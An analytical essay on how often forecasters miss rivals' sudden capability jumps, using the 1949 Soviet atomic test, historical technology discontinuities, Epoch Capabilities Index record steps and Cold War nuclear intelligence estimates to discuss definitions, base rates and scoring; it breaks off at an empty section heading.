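# How often forecasters miss sudden capability jumps by rival AI developers

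## Deciding what counts as a missed jump

Governments, AI companies and independent forecasters try to judge the progress of rival developers from a partial view of their work, and sometimes a rival turns out to be further ahead than they thought. How often this happens matters to anyone who plans around a lead, which is how long one developer has a capability before a rival does. Nobody appears to have published a dataset of such cases for AI, so an estimate has to draw on partial evidence from older technological races and from the record of AI forecasting. It also needs a rule for what counts as a miss. The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, is useful for working out that rule because historians have published both the earlier American estimates and the later dispute over how wrong they were.

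### The Soviet test of 1949

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for estimating the date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces its forecasts. In October 1946 ORE expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it doubted that the Soviets could have one before 1953 and was almost certain that they could not before 1951. By July 1948 it put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953, and it repeated both estimates on 24 August 1949, five days before the explosion. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of related declassified documents, found an ORE paper from 20 September, three weeks after the test, that still gave mid-1953.

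Outside the CIA, guesses of how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb ran from two years to never. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, gave three different ranges within three months in 1945, ending with 15 to 20 years. The physicist Leo Szilard thought it would take six years. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote that it would take five, which meant about 1951. Gordin notes that people with more access to secret information tended to give later dates, which were less accurate. Groves, for instance, knew that his side controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and most outsiders did not.

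It is hard to establish who dissented. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a blog post on Gordin's book, credits the Air Force as the one institution that got the date right. In his own essay, Gordin says only that the Air Force favoured a short timeline and the Navy a long one, and that each had an institutional interest in its answer. A State Department memo from the summer of 1949 shows that the Air Force by then had a seat on the interagency committee that endorsed mid-1953, so the credit looks doubtful, at least for the final estimate. Northrup and Rock, who took part in detecting the test, record that one agency's director of intelligence had earlier objected that the December 1947 estimate was optimistic and would lull its readers into false security. In *Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, Nancy Gallagher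 points to several scientists and diplomats who had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Saying that the Soviets could do so is a weaker prediction than saying that they probably would, and the difference matters when scoring these forecasts.

The estimates depended heavily on how much uranium the Soviets had. ORE's analysts based their figure for Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys and trusted it over newer evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal. The shipments implied a Soviet output of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but ORE set that figure aside because the known reserves could not support it.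 The analysts also based their timeline on the American project and did not allow for what the Soviets gained from espionage or from knowing that a bomb would work.

Groves had a different reason for his long estimate. American industrialists told him that Soviet industry could not supply the precision parts and skilled labour. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, calls this mirror-imaging because Groves presumed that the Soviets would do everything the American way. Many officials also believed that Soviet work had begun only after the war. A RAND study described in Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* dated its start to about the same time as the American effort.

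Historians disagree about which failing did the most damage. Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* blames the break-up of a centralised intelligence operation after 1945. The reviewers in the roundtable are unconvinced, and they seem to have the stronger case. Timothy McDonnell observes that the wartime operation settled the question of Germany's nuclear progress only once Allied troops had reached German laboratories, and that similar access to Soviet laboratories was impossible however intelligence was organised. Gallagher thinks that officials who wanted to keep the nuclear monopoly shut out the scientists who doubted it would last, which could also be true.

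The detection went better than the forecast. On 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a paper filter that gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the alert threshold of 50. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural causes had set off the other 111. Tracerlab, a contractor, separated the fission products and used their rates of decay to estimate when the bomb had exploded. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that the estimate was within an hour of the true time. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Soviets had meant to keep it secret, and less than two years earlier a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, had expressed grave doubts that anyone could detect a distant explosion.

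### Four choices behind the verdict

Officials disagreed about whether the CIA had missed the first Soviet nuclear test. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the agency's director, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that he didn't think it had been taken by surprise, since the error was only "a few months". Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Historians also disagree about the size of the error. Burr writes in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* that the test came one to four years sooner than analysts expected, while the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the gap at nearly three years. These people mostly agree on the facts, but they made different choices about four things that anyone counting misses has to settle beforehand.

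Counting missed jumps requires a dated event to compare each forecast with. "Getting the bomb" could mean a working reactor, a first explosion or a stockpile, and Gordin thinks most forecasters in the 1940s never said which they meant. The Soviets set off their first explosion in August 1949 but, according to Burr, began producing weapons in quantity only in 1953. A forecaster who had said "1953" and meant a usable arsenal would therefore have been right.

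A missed jump also requires a forecast made before the event, with its conditions attached. McDonnell cites a CIA estimate of July 1949 that the Soviets could not build a bomb before mid-1951. The State Department memo on that estimate shows that mid-1951 applied only if the Soviets relied on heavy-water reactors alone; otherwise the earliest date was mid-1950. The Soviets used a graphite reactor, so mid-1950 is the fair date to score. The forecast's deadline also affects whether it counts as a miss. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in April 1946 that the secret would probably last no more than five years, which came true if read literally.

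The definition also needs a probability threshold. An event counts as a miss if forecasters gave it less than a 50% probability and it happened, and as a strong miss if they gave it less than 10%. ORE attached no percentages to its dates, so anyone scoring it must supply them. The July 1948 text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, describes completion by mid-1950 as "remotely possible". Most readers would put that well under 10%, and a test took place even earlier, in August 1949.

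Last comes a measure of size. The gap between forecast and event depends on which of ORE's dates one uses:

| ORE's forecast | Date given | How early the test came |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable date (July 1948) | mid-1953 | about 46 months |
| Earliest possible date (July 1948) | mid-1950 | about 10 months |
| "Absolute lower limit" (June 1947) | January 1950 | about 4 months |

Hillenkoetter's defence uses the lower rows. This reduces the error in months but makes the miss a stronger one, because the forecaster had given almost no chance to an event before the earliest possible date. Someone who gave mid-1953 only as the most likely date might still have allowed a fair chance of 1949. A count limited to errors of a year or more would include the Soviet test under the first reading but not under the other two.

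A capability jump is an improvement larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time. Its size can also mean the number of months or years of progress at the earlier rate that it equals, and this second meaning matters more for AI. The Soviet bomb fits this definition poorly because there was no earlier series of Soviet bombs to extrapolate from. The Soviets were also not unusually fast. They tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, having started well before it, while the American project had taken three and a half years. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) had expected them to be slow, so it clearly missed the 1949 test, but it is doubtful at best that the test was a capability jump.

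### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once an event has a date and a forecast has a threshold, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | Event happened by the date | Event did not happen by the date |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast "yes" (above 50%)** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Forecast "no" (below 50%)** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A forecast of exactly 50% belongs in neither row. The Soviet test is a miss. Gordin mentions a hit, the Chinese test of 1964, which American officials announced a few weeks before it took place. The German bomb that American scientists feared during the war would be a false alarm if they gave it better than even odds by some stated date, but the roundtable mentions only their fear and gives no odds. Joshua Rovner, another of its reviewers, adds that the harm done by each of the two errors varies from place to place. Overlooking a Nazi bomb could have been catastrophic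 and overestimating one did little harm, whereas in 2003 a false alarm helped lead to the invasion of Iraq.

Three rates come out of the table, and people easily confuse them:

- Share of events missed = misses ÷ (hits + misses)
- Share of "no" forecasts that proved wrong = misses ÷ (misses + correct rejections)
- Share of "yes" forecasts that proved wrong = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose that forecasters judge 100 possible jumps, of which 10 happen, and that they score 4 hits, 6 misses, 6 false alarms and 84 correct rejections. They missed 60% of the jumps, but only 6 of their 90 "no" forecasts, about 7%, were wrong. Either figure could be reported as how often forecasters miss a jump. A government whose analysts have just told it that a rival is *not* about to leap ahead needs the second. Neither can be calculated from a list of famous surprises, because such a list includes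 only the misses and leaves out the hits, false alarms and correct rejections.

The staff treated each air-filter alert as a reason to look further. If each alert counts as a "yes", 111 of the 112 "yes" answers were wrong, but the system caught the one event that occurred. ORE, by contrast, raised no alarm and missed it. Counting only misses or only false alarms would make the filters seem flawless or useless, respectively.

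The number of correct rejections depends on how long a period each forecast covers. If ORE had been asked at the start of each year from 1947 whether the Soviets would test a bomb that year, it would presumably have answered "no" each time. It would have been right in 1947 and 1948 and wrong in 1949, a failure rate of one in three. If it had been asked the same question about each month from November 1946, it would have failed once in 34 forecasts. ORE's skill is the same in both cases, so a failure rate is meaningful only alongside the length of the period each forecast covers.

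### Base rates and scores

The base rate is how often an event happened in a set of comparable past cases, 10 in 100 in the invented example above. Choosing that set, called the reference class, is often the harder part. As Gordin points out, anyone asking in 1945 how long a country needs to build an atomic bomb had two cases to go on: the Americans, who had succeeded in three and a half years, and the Germans, who had failed. The base rate of success was therefore one in two, but the class was almost too small to use. Widening it to all large wartime weapons projects would have added cases that were less similar to building an atomic bomb.

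Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of 50 events a 20% chance is well calibrated if about 10 of them happen. Each of those 10 is still a miss by the definition above, so a miss is not always a mistake, and a count of misses alone cannot show that anyone reasoned badly. If half of the events a forecaster gave a 20% chance happened, that would show bad reasoning.

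The Brier score measures accuracy as the average of (*p* − *o*)² across forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the Soviet test a 5% chance of happening by the end of 1949 would score (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, on that question, while someone who gave it 40% would score 0.36. Both forecasts missed, but the Brier score shows how far off each one was, which the table does not.

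A forecaster can be well calibrated and still miss most jumps. In the example with 100 possible jumps, a forecaster who answers "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks respectable, but misses all 10 jumps that happened. When jumps are rare, a score averaged over all questions mostly reflects the cases where nothing happened, so it can hide these misses.

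### Kinds of miss, and surprise

Forecasters may not know that a capability is possible, or they may know but misjudge when it will arrive or who will have it. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), written for the US Army, uses a Defense Intelligence Agency list of four types of surprise that overlaps with these three mistakes. A rare major breakthrough, such as stealth aircraft, corresponds to not knowing what was possible. "Temporal surprise", when a group develops something faster than others anticipated, is a mistake about timing. Secret advances by a second party, where the technology may be old but its production is unexpected, come close to a mistake about who will have it. The inventive use of existing equipment, such as the German tank divisions of 1940, doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

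ORE misjudged when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, but Truman, according to Houghton, thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, so his mistake was about who would build one. Because the same event can be a different kind of mistake for different forecasters, a count should record the kind separately for each forecaster.

Surprise is different from a miss. The National Academies define surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience, so it depends on the observer. Gordin writes that the Soviet test surprised even those who had "basically gotten the question right". Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, at first refused to believe the evidence from the filters. Analysts can also miss a jump without being very surprised. If they put a rival's success at 45% and it succeeds, they have missed by definition, but few of them will be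 shocked. Newspaper accounts of alarm, including those about the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, are evidence of surprise, but establishing a miss requires a dated forecast.

### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

Gordin himself makes the comparison with AI, where many competing organisations hold private information and the secrecy is now corporate rather than military. The event is also less clearly defined, since an AI system has no equivalent of a first explosion. The nearest substitute is usually a result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known solutions. Testers give the same tasks to different models and compare the scores. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

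A series of such scores provides the trend that was missing in 1949. If a rival's best score has been rising by one point a month and its next model, released a month later, scores six points higher, the rival has made six months of progress in one month, measured at the earlier rate. Forecasters could then be asked a question that can be settled afterwards, such as "Will this developer release a model by 31 December that scores at least 60% on this benchmark when an independent group runs the test?"

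Benchmark scores are imperfect evidence. A developer that reports its own results can choose flattering settings, and a model trained on the test questions will score higher than it should. Scores also bunch together near the top of the scale, so a real jump can look small. Outsiders also use research papers, purchases of computing hardware, company statements and leaks, but this evidence is open to dispute, as the calcium shipments were.

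Outsiders also observe a capability some time after the developer has it, a delay called the release lag. In 1949 the public learned of the first Soviet atomic test 25 days after it happened, and would have waited longer without the filters that collected its fallout. An AI developer can use a model internally before releasing it, or never release it. The same capability can therefore have two dates, the date the developer first had it and the date outsiders could first test it. A forecast that a rival would not reach some level by June can be right about what the rival had released and wrong about what it already had internally.

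## Measuring how often technologies jump above trend

A forecaster measures a jump in years of earlier progress by fitting a line to the earlier results and extending it to the date of the new one. AI Impacts, a research project on how AI might develop, applied this method to a wide range of older technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example in which the best result on some measure was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then raises it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at that rate, but five years have passed, so the jump equals 95 years of earlier progress.

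The number and size of the jumps one finds depend heavily on which trend line one fits. The SS Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. If their size was growing exponentially, the Great Eastern came about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, roughly along a hyperbola, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. For land speed records, a single straight line through all the data gives no jump of more than ten years, while several shorter lines give four.

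### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The investigation covered 38 trends, although Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, also gives the number as 37. Its staff called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of earlier progress and moderate if it was worth ten to a hundred years. They also judged by eye whether each one clearly broke from the earlier trend. Ten events produced a large and clear jump in at least one trend:

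| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
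| George Washington Bridge | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor, 1987 | warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Five more events caused clear jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the fitted trend, and often more than a hundred, but Grace did not find this remarkable because the earlier trends were so noisy, short or sparse. For example, two little-known cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be over a thousand years ahead, probably because nobody now knows much about earlier gins.

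The rate of large, clear jumps depends on how they are counted. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one in their recorded history. The average trend had 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points in an average trend and 14% of the total progress. The relevant rate is 0.1% for a question about next year and 1.4% for a question about the next record. AI Impacts gets a lower yearly rate, about 0.02%, if it pools all the years of all the trends, because a few trends start with thousands of years of very poor data.

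These rates do not describe technology in general, because the staff of AI Impacts (2019) picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They began with around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, many from people who answered the project's questions on Facebook and Quora, and Discover reported that the project paid between $50 and $500 for examples. The staff therefore call their result a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. They also followed some trends for only part of their history, so those trends may contain uncounted jumps.

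The kind of measure also seems to matter. When AI Impacts (2015) sorted its trends by type, 11 of the 16 that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had a large jump. None of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump, and only two had a jump of any size. A benchmark score for an AI model is closer to the second type, which would suggest a lower rate for AI, but six trends are a small sample.

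The investigation included two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years. AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress on labelling images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that Grace noted a 2008 result that was four years ahead of trend. A ten-year threshold is far too coarse for studying jumps by rival AI developers. The first frontier model in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) came out in March 2023, so a jump in AI could matter a great deal to competitors and still fall below the threshold.

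Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBCO and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it is right, forecasters who have just seen a jump should expect faster progress instead of extending the old trend.

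### A sample that nobody chose for its jumps

A rougher count avoids most of the selection bias by starting from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps when they compiled it. Of 50 technologies from that list, 19 appeared to have had a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps looked big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. If only a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which is a guess, the share falls to 8%. The two percentages use different definitions of a jump, so the range between them is not a margin of error.

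In the same data, leaving out printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 for older technologies. This implies a yearly chance of about 1% for a technology that ever has a big jump, and about 0.1% for one picked at random. The second figure matches AI Impacts' rate, but probably by luck, since AI Impacts chose promising trends and then averaged over much longer histories. The individual waits ranged from 13 to 163 years, and the chance of a jump may not have been the same every year.

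The count relies on one person's judgement, based mostly on encyclopedia entries, and someone interested in jumps may be inclined to find them. Critics also pointed out that some entries cover a whole field, such as robotics, while others cover a single product, such as condoms, and that a broad field has more chances to contain at least one jump. This matters for AI, which is a very broad field. Big jumps appeared in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries, but the broad entries had more medium-sized ones. AI Impacts had examined eight of the technologies in more depth and found a jump in only three.

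A more basic objection is that nearly everything looks gradual with enough archives and hindsight. A few specialists may have watched a number rise for years while decision-makers were caught off guard. Steady growth in European ships would have meant little to observers in Tokugawa Japan. The objection seems right for anyone judging a rival, because a historian's smooth trend line uses results that the rival may not have published at the time.

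### How far a trend forecast goes wrong by chance

A technology can beat its trend without any breakthrough, simply because progress is uneven. Farmer and Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), work out how large such errors should be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Each technology has its own *μ* and *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if the cost falls unusually far one year, the next year's change starts from the new, lower level.

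To forecast *τ* years ahead, one takes the latest value and adds *τ* times the estimated drift. Farmer and Lafond split the resulting error into two parts. The estimate of the drift will be slightly off, and the same mistake repeats every year. Random shocks also accumulate along the way. If the shocks are independent and the forecaster estimated the drift from *m* past changes, the expected squared error is

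*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *τ* comes from the shocks and *τ*²/*m* from the misjudged drift. With ten past changes to learn from, the typical error one year ahead is about 1.05 times *K*. Ten years ahead it is about 4.5 times *K*, and half of the squared error now comes from the drift. A longer record would shrink that half but do nothing about the shocks. Because some technologies are much more volatile than others, Farmer and Lafond scale the errors by each technology's volatility, which lets them pool the errors at each horizon.

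Under the model's assumption that shocks follow a normal distribution, noise alone will push about 2% of yearly changes more than two standard deviations above the forecast. Someone who searches fifty yearly changes should therefore expect to find about one apparent jump. To avoid counting noise as jumps, AI Impacts judged whether each departure was clear of the earlier scatter, which is less exact but works better with patchy records.

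A random walk with normally distributed shocks underestimates the chance of the largest jumps. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. A normal distribution fitted to the earlier progress would have given such a jump practically no chance. The random walk is therefore more useful for ordinary forecasting errors than for events like those in the table above.

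### Record steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

For AI, the ECI provides a trend measured in months. In Epoch AI's published table of scores as of 1 September 2026, the top score rose in 17 steps from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This counts each model that beat every earlier one, and only the best when two came out on the same day. The median step was 2.0 points.

Only two steps exceeded five points, and both came from OpenAI's o1 models. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and it scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The full o1 added another 6.0 on 17 December. The next largest step was 3.2 points. Counting from o1-preview, which came out the same day as o1-mini and scored slightly lower, would make the two steps 5.8 and 6.9 points.

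The size of the first step in months of progress depends on the earlier pace assumed. The last column subtracts the 2.8 months between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini.

| Earlier pace | Points a year | 6.6 points equal | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 26.6 months | 23.8 months |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 7.0 months | 4.2 months |
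| Epoch AI's fit for non-reasoning models | 6 | 13.3 months | 10.5 months |
| Epoch AI's fit for reasoning models | 14 | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |

The same step was therefore a jump of two years or of three months, depending on the trend line. Forecasters in the summer of 2024 could not have used either of Epoch AI's fits, which include later models, but they could have justified using either of the other two rows. The best score rose 3.8 points in the 15 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but nearly all of that rise came in the last four months, after Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of the faster growth to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so an alert forecaster might have spotted it in time.

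The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and its 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of that interval, the earlier pace was about 7 points a year and o1-mini's step equals 11 months of progress. If it is at the top, the best score did not rise in those 15 months, so no number of months at that pace would equal o1-mini's step.

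Like the random-walk model, Epoch AI's prediction intervals can be used to check whether a jump might be noise. Based on Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models, 90% of new records around the time of o1-mini should have scored between about 127 and 138. o1-mini scored 136.6, which was high but inside the range, while the full o1 scored 142.7, well outside it. This test uses some hindsight because the trend line includes models released up to February 2025.

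Two large steps out of 17 is 12%, but that rate probably overstates the evidence, because both steps came from the same company and the same new method within about three months. It may be fairer to count them as one episode in 39 months, which is far too little data for a reliable rate. The episode fits Grace's pattern of jumps that come with a change of pace, as growth on Epoch AI's fitted lines rose from 6 points a year to 14.

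A second jump may have occurred since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, five points more than the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's September trend gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval reaching about 174. Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend, at the edge of what ordinary scatter would produce. Bogaart and her colleagues caution that this is a single data point.

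Revisions to the index complicate such comparisons. Lee gave Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and comparing the new 174 with that older score gives a step of eight points instead of five. Epoch AI had meanwhile changed its statistical method, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, though Bogaart and her colleagues put the average effect on stronger models at only about one point. The September trend also uses the older scores, so part of Fable 5.2's lead over it could come from revisions. The list of records changes between editions too. In another 2026 table from Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro, and so sets no record.

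The fitted line and the random walk also give different forecasts after a jump. A forecaster using Epoch AI's line expects the next records to move back towards it, reaching about 182 a year after Fable 5.2. A forecaster using the random walk adds a year's growth to the latest score and expects 188. The forecasts differ by about five months of progress, and one new score cannot show which model is right.

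### Predictable jumps and surprises without a jump

Someone may have forecast a jump in a trend, so not every jump is a miss. Grace thinks that observers could plausibly have predicted the jump in transatlantic speed caused by the first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7 of August 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it travels at roughly 7,000 knots, many times faster than any aeroplane of the time. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and anyone following them could have seen that the record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range. Similarly, planes had been getting faster for years before the flight of 1919, but none counted towards the transatlantic record until one could fly the whole distance.

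Superconductors were much harder to foresee than the missile. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but YBCO superconducts at over 90. Forecasters who relied on the theory would have missed that jump. AI Impacts gives the missile a larger jump, but it's possible that no forecaster missed it.

A rival can also surprise people without moving the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, as large a step as any in the list of records, but it isn't on that list because o1 had already scored three points more than R1. A rival can also take the lead with a very small step. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, mostly without a notable jump.

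Release dates can also hide a jump. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored 2.4 points above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Epoch AI's table also gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024, three days after o1's. If o3 was already as capable in December as the version released in April, the best score rose by 4.4 points in three days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never led.

GPT-4 is missing from the count for another reason. Epoch AI considers it the first genuine frontier model in the data, so there is no earlier frontier trend to compare it with, just as there was none for the Soviet bomb. GPT-4 then led for about a year, longer than any model since, and may well have been a larger jump than o1.

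A high score on the index may also exaggerate what a model can do in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

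## Counting how often governments and companies misjudged rivals

The fullest record of forecasts about rival governments concerns nuclear weapons. American and British intelligence regularly estimated which countries were trying to build them, and many of these documents are now public. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, explains that a single miss may be bad luck, so the standard way to judge forecasters is to score many of their judgements at once. Researchers have done this for nuclear estimates at least three times, and their results seem to contradict one another.

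### Three counts that seem to disagree

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, studied American intelligence on 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, he found that the United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of them, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. In *Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier conference paper on 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to develop the bomb, Montgomery and Adam Mount similarly found that overestimates were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. They mainly blamed the influence of existing policy.

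Alex Bollfrass compared how American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In an article for Good Authority, he writes that British and American estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. When agencies erred, they usually underestimated a country's progress, and since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

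*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) scored almost 200 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct, a result between the other two.

| Study | What it counts | What the forecasts were about | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | 16 countries | Nuclear capabilities | 1940s to 1990s | Overestimates in nine countries |
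| Bollfrass | Estimates by several governments | Progress towards a weapon | Cold War | American and British estimates right over 90% of the time |
| Miller | 199 judgements by one government | Intentions | 1957 to 1966 | 78% right |

Much of the gap between Montgomery's and Bollfrass's results could come from counting different units. Suppose an agency writes ten estimates on each of 16 countries and makes a single mistake on each of nine countries. It has then misjudged nine of 16 countries (56%) but got only nine of 160 estimates wrong (about 6%). These numbers are invented, but they show that both headline results could describe the same agency. A government needs the rate per estimate to decide whether to trust a particular report, and the rate per country to judge whether it will misjudge a rival at some point over several decades.

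The choice of countries also affects the counts. Montgomery's 16 had all been suspected of pursuing nuclear weapons, so his count leaves out easy cases. Miller's judgements cover 34 countries and one grouping of NATO or European states, including countries like Norway and Denmark, where analysts could be right by saying that nothing would happen.

An agency can also judge a country's intentions correctly while missing its capabilities. In 1978 Argentina started a secret plant to enrich uranium, which can be used for reactor fuel or a bomb, and it announced the plant in November 1983. British assessments from 1979 and 1980 found no evidence that Argentina intended to build weapons. Bollfrass's later article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, treats this as a fair conclusion even though the British did not know about the plant. American assessments before the announcement do not mention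 the plant either, although the CIA claimed in 1985 that it had known since 1981. A former Argentine official recalled that an American embassy attaché once asked to inspect the site because of satellite images, and that his hosts camouflaged everything before he arrived. These assessments would count as correct rejections if scored on intentions, but as a miss if scored on capabilities.

The disagreement about direction remains, and it extends to individual countries. Montgomery lists North Korea among the overestimates, partly because he doubted American warnings in the early 2000s about a uranium enrichment programme. Bollfrass, writing in 2018 as North Korea came close to having missiles that could reach American cities, says that American intelligence underestimated the country. They were judging different claims at different times, so labelling North Korea only as an overestimate or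 an underestimate would leave out one of their judgements.

### India as an overestimate and an underestimate

Whether an estimate of India's nuclear progress counts as accurate depends heavily on which milestone the scorer uses. India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, India decided to build an arsenal only in 1989 and could probably deliver weapons from about 1990.

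Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability in the next five years. India's test came five years and four months later, so the forecast was literally correct. In a second report that year, the committee thought it unlikely that India would start a weapons programme within five years, unless India expected a large Chinese attack. It also promised ministers six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground one. The test came within five years of this second report, and there was no warning. The committee had acknowledged that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice, which arguably covers the 1974 test, but Bollfrass still considers its reassurance unfounded. Changing a report's date by a few months can therefore turn a correct rejection into a miss.

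An American estimate of August 1972 gave a "roughly even" chance that India would test a nuclear device in the next several years and call it peaceful. That forecast looks rather good in hindsight, but it can't be counted in a two-by-two table whose rows are "test predicted" and "no test predicted". The same document included a prediction that after a test India would probably make a few devices it could use as weapons. India did not, so that prediction was a false alarm.

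Whether some forecasts were correct depends on how the event is defined. Days after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, American analysts gave better than even odds that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. If the event is a decision to build an arsenal, they were wrong by about two decades. Bollfrass takes a broader view of what India was doing and counts a similar CIA warning from December 1964 as correct.

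The agencies also made opposite errors about the same programme. In 1965 the British thought that India could test a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, and in 1966 the Americans thought it could do so within a year. Both overestimated India's technical ability. Yet the British underestimated its willingness to test, and American intelligence, which had given even odds of a test in 1972, gave no warning of the one in 1974. A study could therefore correctly count India as an overestimate or an underestimate, depending on whether it measured capability or intentions.

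In his article, Bollfrass faults at least three of about a dozen British assessments of India. That error rate is much higher than the one he reported for British and American estimates in general, but he chose India and Argentina because their programmes were ambiguous. An accuracy rate of over 90% that includes many easily assessed countries is weak evidence of how well an agency will do on a hard one.

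### Rebuilding Miller's four cells

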